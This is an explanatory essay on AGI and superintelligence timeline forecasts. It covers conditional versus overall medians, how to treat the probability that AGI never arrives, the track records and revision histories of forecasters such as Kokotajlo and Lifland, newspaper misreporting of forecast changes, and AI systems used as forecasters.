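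The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It also costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. This is a much lower standard than superintelligence. (A footnote in the Institute's post describes a harder milestone, beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

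The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The Institute's heading for these results ends "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Without the condition, that is too early. To get the overall probability for any year, multiply by *q*:

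P(arrival by *t*) = *q* × P(arrival by *t*, if it arrives at all)

Here "at all" means before 2100, so *q* is 0.8:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, AGI is less likely than not to arrive by 2050. The overall median is the year in which the middle column reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. A straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts that year at 2057 or 2058, over seven years later than the date in the heading.

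The same division works for other values of *q*. For someone who agreed with the experts' conditional dates but gave AGI a 90% chance of ever arriving, the overall median would be the conditional curve's 56th percentile, in about 2053. At 70%, it would be the 71st percentile, in about 2063. At 50%, it would be the end of the conditional curve, and below 50% there would be no overall median.

The experts' overall dates are approximate because the calculation multiplies panel medians, and the product of two medians isn't necessarily the median of the products. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 60%, 80% and 100% chance of arriving, and their conditional chances by 2050 are 30%, 50% and 70% in some order. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in the real survey. Depending on how the answers are paired, the panel's median overall chance by 2050 could be as low as 30% or as high as 50%. The organizer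 should therefore convert each person's answers into an overall chance before combining them.

The cutoff also affects the conditional median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, 60% by 2065, 80% by 2100 and 95% by 2200. The median is 2050 if AGI arrives before 2100, and about 2056 if it arrives before 2200. The forecaster's overall median is between 2057 and 2058 whichever cutoff is used, so it is better for comparing surveys with different cutoffs.

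Some panelists may have overlooked the condition that AGI arrives and given their overall median instead. An organizer can check this by also asking for the unconditional probability of AGI by 2050. A person who gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving and a conditional median of 2050 should answer 40%, which is half of 80%.

The same wave included nearer-term forecasts, which already looked too cautious when the survey closed. The longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The median dates for reaching eight hours were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

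A panel that underestimated progress over the following few weeks has probably also put AGI somewhat too late. But faster progress on software tasks is much better evidence about the conditional dates than about the remaining 20%, much of which may have nothing to do with the pace of progress. If the panel gives the dates and the 20% as separate answers, the Institute can see which of them changes when it asks again.

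The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, while the median for the public was 35%. A person who gives 35% has no median date before the end of 2050, so a survey that asked only for a median year would have had to discard their answer or force them to invent a year.

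### What "never" can mean

Forecasters give probability to "never" for very different reasons. They may think superintelligence is impossible or too hard to build, or that people could build it but a catastrophe or a permanent ban will stop them. If a survey only covers years up to a cutoff, "never" also includes people who expect superintelligence after that year.

In Samotsvety's footnotes, both forecasters without a 90th percentile gave AGI an 80% to 90% chance of ever arriving. One attributed the remaining probability to catastrophes from which humanity wouldn't recover. The other cited existential risks other than misaligned AI, and added that these risks rise as more advanced AI becomes available, for example in the command of nuclear weapons.

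Both were among the forecasters most optimistic about AI progress, with the two earliest medians in the group, 2034 and 2035. If we take the middle of their range, 85%, as the chance that AGI ever arrives, their chances of AGI by 2100 rise from 78% and 80% to 92% and 94% on the condition that it does arrive. On that condition, their 90th percentiles fall before 2100, earlier than those of four of the other six. Ranking their missing answers last puts them among the most pessimistic forecasters.

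Using these conditional dates instead would put the group's median 90th percentile between 2104 and 2110, compared with 2160 when the answers are dropped and 2225 when they are ranked last. It would also mix two forecasts that exclude catastrophes with six that may not, so it would have been better to ask all eight forecasters about catastrophes separately.

Sentinel's question excluded catastrophes and slowdowns by governments or AI companies, so "never" can't refer to those outcomes. A forecaster with no 90th percentile under those conditions thinks there is more than a 10% chance that unhindered development never produces superintelligence. Sentinel's strict standard of "every cognitive task" makes this easier to believe.

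In January 2026, the AI Futures Project stated that AGI and superintelligence "will eventually be built", so its 90th percentiles of 2165 and 2195 mostly reflect a long delay rather than the possibility that they never arrive. Since August, its forecasts have excluded deliberate slowdowns, including a permanent ban. Comparing the January and August tails would therefore combine the effect of this exclusion with any change in the project's views about the technology.

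Temporary obstacles should also produce late dates. Samotsvety noted that its forecast for 2030 depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan, and that AGI by 2030 was roughly 20% more likely if neither happened. If that is a relative increase, the group's average rises from 31% to 37%. A war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips for years, but most of the lost probability would move to the 2030s and 2040s instead of to "never". A ten-year pause would also mostly move probability to later dates.

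A forecast can gain a percentile it lacked when its conditions change. Suppose that, for the invented forecaster whose arrival curve levels off at 80%, the 20% for "never" consists of 10% for a catastrophe, 5% for a permanent ban and 5% for superintelligence being impossible. Excluding the catastrophe and the ban leaves 85% of the original probability, including the 80% for arrival. The chance of arrival rises to 80/85, or 94%, so the forecast now has a 90th percentile. It falls in about 2077, when the original curve reaches 0.9 × 85%, or 76.5%.

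Removing "never" from a forecast and rescaling the other probabilities tends to give too early a date for when superintelligence would arrive without a catastrophe, because a catastrophe has more time to prevent a late arrival than an early one. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in either 2030 or 2080 if nothing interfered, with equal probability, and there is a 50% chance that a catastrophe between those years prevents the later arrival. The forecaster gives 50% to 2030, 25% to 2080 and 25% to "never". Rescaling gives 2030 a 67% chance, but the right figure would be 50% if catastrophes couldn't happen. The 67% is the probability of an early arrival given that superintelligence arrives. Someone who wants to know how fast the technology would advance without interruption has to ask the forecaster directly.

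Surveys that stop at a fixed year don't separate these possibilities. In a 2022 forecasting tournament described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Their median probabilities were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100, which leaves about a 25% chance that he would not do so by 2100. If half of that 25% belongs to the following century, the chance of "never" is only about 12%. The LEAP panel's 20% has the same ambiguity, and it also includes worlds in which AGI exists but most panelists don't agree that it does.

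### Publishing the probability without inventing a date

A reader of Ord's essay suggested giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, as American colleges do for applicants' test scores. For the hypothetical forecaster these are 2030, 2035 and 2067, and the 20% chance of "never" can be reported alongside them. This works only for forecasters who give superintelligence at least a 75% chance of arriving, because below that the 75th percentile is "never" and the range again has no upper year.

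Ord also divided Kokotajlo's TED-AI forecast among American presidential terms, with a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. Probabilities for periods always add up to 100%, so "never" can have its own row. The invented forecaster's chances for superintelligence would be 10% by the end of 2028, 40% from 2029 to 2035, 30% from 2036 to 2100, and 20% never. An organizer can average each row across a panel without choosing a date for forecasters who don't have one.

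## How past revisions have fared and been reported

Nobody can score a forecast date for superintelligence until superintelligence arrives or the date passes. But many of the same forecasters also predicted benchmark results and revenue, and those outcomes are known. Later evidence can also show whether they revised their long-range dates in a sensible direction.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

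Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited its followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI analyzed the 421 entries in early 2026 with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most participants came from AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, so they weren't a cross-section of experts. About three quarters had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

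| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

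The worst miss was on Cybench. Based on some participants' explanations, Epoch AI suspects that they didn't extrapolate the existing trend, or thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly because forecasts that were too low offset others that were too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median was about 30% too low among forecasts made before the announcement and about 10% too high among those made after it.

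Participants did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey form gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the starting figure, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct start, so the outdated figure explains roughly half of the miss in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue reached 4.8 times its true starting level in a year.

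The forecasters also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when the result was about 0.6%. Three other questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that would have come from answering 50% each time.

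About a third of the participants also gave 80% ranges. Across seven questions, 77% of these ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. For revenue, only 58% did.

Ajeya Cotra came third and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th. On the benchmark questions, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them sooner. The difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39), so a year of benchmark results gave no reason to prefer either group's dates.

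### Eighteen months of underestimates

Most forecasts from 2025 about later dates underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of these forecasts in October 2026, including Todd's own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
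| Most forecasters on the LEAP panel | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |

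Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, although it was meant as a fast scenario.

Todd gives two reasons for the errors in the earlier forecasts. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't appreciated that early in a benchmark's life, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

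It would be risky to assume that forecasters will always underestimate the pace of change. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. One acceleration in AI progress could have caused all five misses in the table, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

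One of LEAP's misses was also less dramatic than it looked. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five problems out of only 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

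The panel's forecasts have since moved in the direction of the evidence. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked again how important AI would be in 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters had started lower and moved about twice as far, which halved the gap between the groups, but nobody will know until 2040 whether they moved far enough.

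### The tournament of 2022

Underestimates of AI progress go back further. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

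| Achievement | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave all four outcomes a higher probability than the other group did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same advances in language models, so someone who failed to foresee those advances would probably have missed on every question. If the four outcomes are counted as one surprise of average size, the evidence favors the experts by only about 3 to 1.

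The experts may also have done better on AI only because they expect technology in general to advance quickly. Experts on climate technology overestimated progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

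An older survey shows that experts don't always underestimate AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 352 AI scientists' predictions about 32 milestones about six years after the survey, and judged that, overall, the scientists had got the pace of progress "just right".

The tournament's long-range forecasts are still open. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI as 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. To count as advanced, an AI had to pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests. The forecast of whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists can be checked sooner. Five AI experts gave this a 9% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 1%.

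### What short-range accuracy can show

A forecast date depends on how fast AI is improving and how far it still has to go, and scores on short-range forecasts mainly test the estimate of speed. Suppose two forecasters both expect superintelligence in five years. One thinks it requires 10 more doublings of some measure of capability, at six months each, while the other thinks it requires 20, at three months each. Over the next year the measure doubles four times, as the second forecaster predicted.

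If the first forecaster now adopts the faster pace but still thinks ten doublings were needed, the remaining six will take 18 months. The second forecaster's remaining 16 will take four years. The second forecaster, who has the better record, now has the later date, and nothing that happened during the year shows which of them is right about how many doublings were needed.

According to Epoch AI, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil forecast different dates largely because they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views about long-term risks. Selecting the most accurate short-range forecasters would therefore not have favored any particular view of long-term AI risk.

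A short-range record is still good evidence about the pace of progress. A forecaster who has predicted several benchmark scores too low should expect faster progress and bring forward any long-range date that depended on the slower pace. The tournament also supports pooling, since the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But the median did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. That rule benefited from the many questions about things that change slowly, and it would fail badly at a turning point.

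Researchers can also check whether a forecaster's long-range answers are consistent without waiting for the outcome. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 3.8% that the world economy would grow more than 15% in a single year before 2070, but a median of 3% that this would happen before 2100. The event can't be less likely by the later date, and if every forecaster had answered consistently, the medians would have been consistent too. At least some of them therefore contradicted themselves, which is a reason to give little weight to the exact numbers.

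### How two forecasters' medians moved

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have unusually long public forecasting records. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a history of their median dates for AGI, which it defines as top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). The tables also include the changes they made later in 2026.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
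| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | None (the forecast was for the point of no return) |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None, but Kokotajlo had just joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work, and probably slower gains from pretraining |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
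| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | None listed |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster growth in time horizons and a lower requirement for automated coding |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue |

| When | Lifland's median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Similar to the estimate of the researcher Holden Karnofsky |
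| July 2022 | 2050 | Had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Not remembered exactly, but probably faster progress, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from a timelines model, and higher RE-Bench scores than expected |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The model's medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder |
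| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI slowed developers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the next model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The new model, with a faster takeoff than it predicted |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |

Some of these numbers are less exact than they look. Kokotajlo's first two medians are reconstructions from a single probability for 2040. When a forecaster named only a year, the project plotted the middle of it, so Lifland's change from "2035" to "January 2035" appears on the chart as a move of half a year. Lifland no longer remembers exactly why two of the largest changes happened. Writing down the reason for each revision at the time would have made the record much more useful.

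Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their forecasts earlier until the spring of 2025 at the latest, later during the rest of that year, and earlier again in 2026. Their move to later dates in 2025 was reasonable at the time. When they graded their scenario's predictions for 2025, they found that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted companies would reach that value.

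The evidence from 2026 then pointed in the opposite direction from that of 2025. Judging by the November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's median is probably back near 2027, where it was from December 2022 to January 2025. If those forecasts prove right, he would have forecast more accurately by ignoring the news of 2025, though that wouldn't show that he reasoned badly.

### New data and corrected models

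Some of these moves responded to news about AI, and others came from correcting or replacing a model. Lifland's move in July 2022 followed new benchmark scores, while the move in November 2025 came from building a different model. The move from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 had both causes, and the published history doesn't show how much of the two-year shift came from each.

A forecaster can separate the effect of new data from the effect of a corrected model by running the old model on the new data first. Suppose the old model gave 2031 with last year's data and gives 2030 with this year's, while the corrected model gives 2033 with this year's. The new data moved the date one year earlier, and the correction moved it three years later. A headline that reported only the two-year delay would make readers think AI progress had slowed, even though it had sped up.

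Corrections to a model show how far to trust it. Between April and November 2025, Lifland's median moved four years later, from 2031 to 2035, mostly because of changes to models. The data-driven revision of April 2026 moved it only about a year and a half. The next correction to such a model could therefore matter more than the next few months of news.

A third group of reasons in the tables concerns other people's opinions. Kokotajlo revised his forecast in February 2025 partly in response to Lifland's reasoning, so when both had later dates by the end of that year, their agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

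### How newspapers reported the changes

After the AI Futures Project published its new model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that its forecasts had slipped by years. The project listed three kinds of mistake in the coverage.

*The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared an old mode with a new median or similar figure. They also attributed to Kokotajlo the default dates on the project's website, which were based on Lifland's inputs. *The Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the project had been confident a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027.

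The effect of the first two mistakes is easy to see with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own dates for AGI:

| Comparison | Dates | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's old mode and new mode | 2027 and 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's old median and new median | 2028 and December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Kokotajlo's old mode and new median | 2027 and December 2030 | About 3½ years |
| Kokotajlo's old mode and Lifland's new median | 2027 and January 2035 | About 7½ years |

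The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later. The first two rows are fair comparisons, but the others exaggerate the change.

The third mistake is confusing a scenario with a forecast. When *AI 2027* came out, its co-author Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five plausible futures would be slower. Other team members had median forecasts in the late 2020s or early 2030s. If 2027 ended without superintelligence, the scenario would be wrong, but most of the team's forecasts would not have failed.

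The project accepted some of the blame because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or new modes. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. It also wrote to the publications, but the only one that replied denied any error. But naming the scenario after a single year had made the misunderstanding very likely.

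Mistakes like these also happen when forecasts get shorter. In November 2026, *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, said in its summary line that the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) had moved five months earlier. But the article explained further down that the five months measured how far AI's acceleration of research was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo's median for SAR had been December 2028, so the new forecast of a likely arrival in 2027 was one to two years earlier.

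### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now predict ordinary events about as well as top human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled people on its ForecastBench test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters at Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question a year earlier, but by only 0.26 this time, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

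The main advantage of using AI to forecast superintelligence is that it can answer many more questions than people can. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) already uses several models to forecast catastrophic risks every week, including how those risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. A similar system could produce an arrival curve every week, with and without a slowdown. Unlike a person who has read METR's assessment of Anthropic and can't forget it, the system could also make the same forecast with and without the assessment, to measure how much the assessment changed the date.

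Nobody has shown that AI forecasts of superintelligence's arrival would be reliable. Such forecasts are usually conditional because they assume no slowdown, and about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. The institute is testing a related skill, predicting the effect of a single change, in a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same position.

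AI progress also seems unusually hard to forecast. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September. Some experts Alexander consulted don't think such misses reveal a special problem with forecasting AI. But it would be unwise to assume that forecasters' success with elections and prices carries over to AI.

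The members of a large panel of AI forecasters might also be much less independent than they look, since many may use the same few underlying models and search the same news. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points despite its size. For now, AI forecasts of superintelligence are best published separately from human ones, alongside the same systems' forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, which can be scored within months.

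### Reading a "timelines moved" headline

Before concluding from a headline that superintelligence is now closer or further away, it is worth checking:

1. Did the same people make both forecasts?
2. Are both dates for the same milestone, with the same assumption about slowdowns?
3. Are both dates medians, or is one of them a mode, the year of a scenario or the raw output of a model?
4. Did the forecasters respond to new data, correct a model or adopt someone else's opinion?
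5. How much did their probability of arrival by one fixed date, such as the end of 2030, change?
6. Is the change large compared with the forecasters' own 25th to 75th percentile range?
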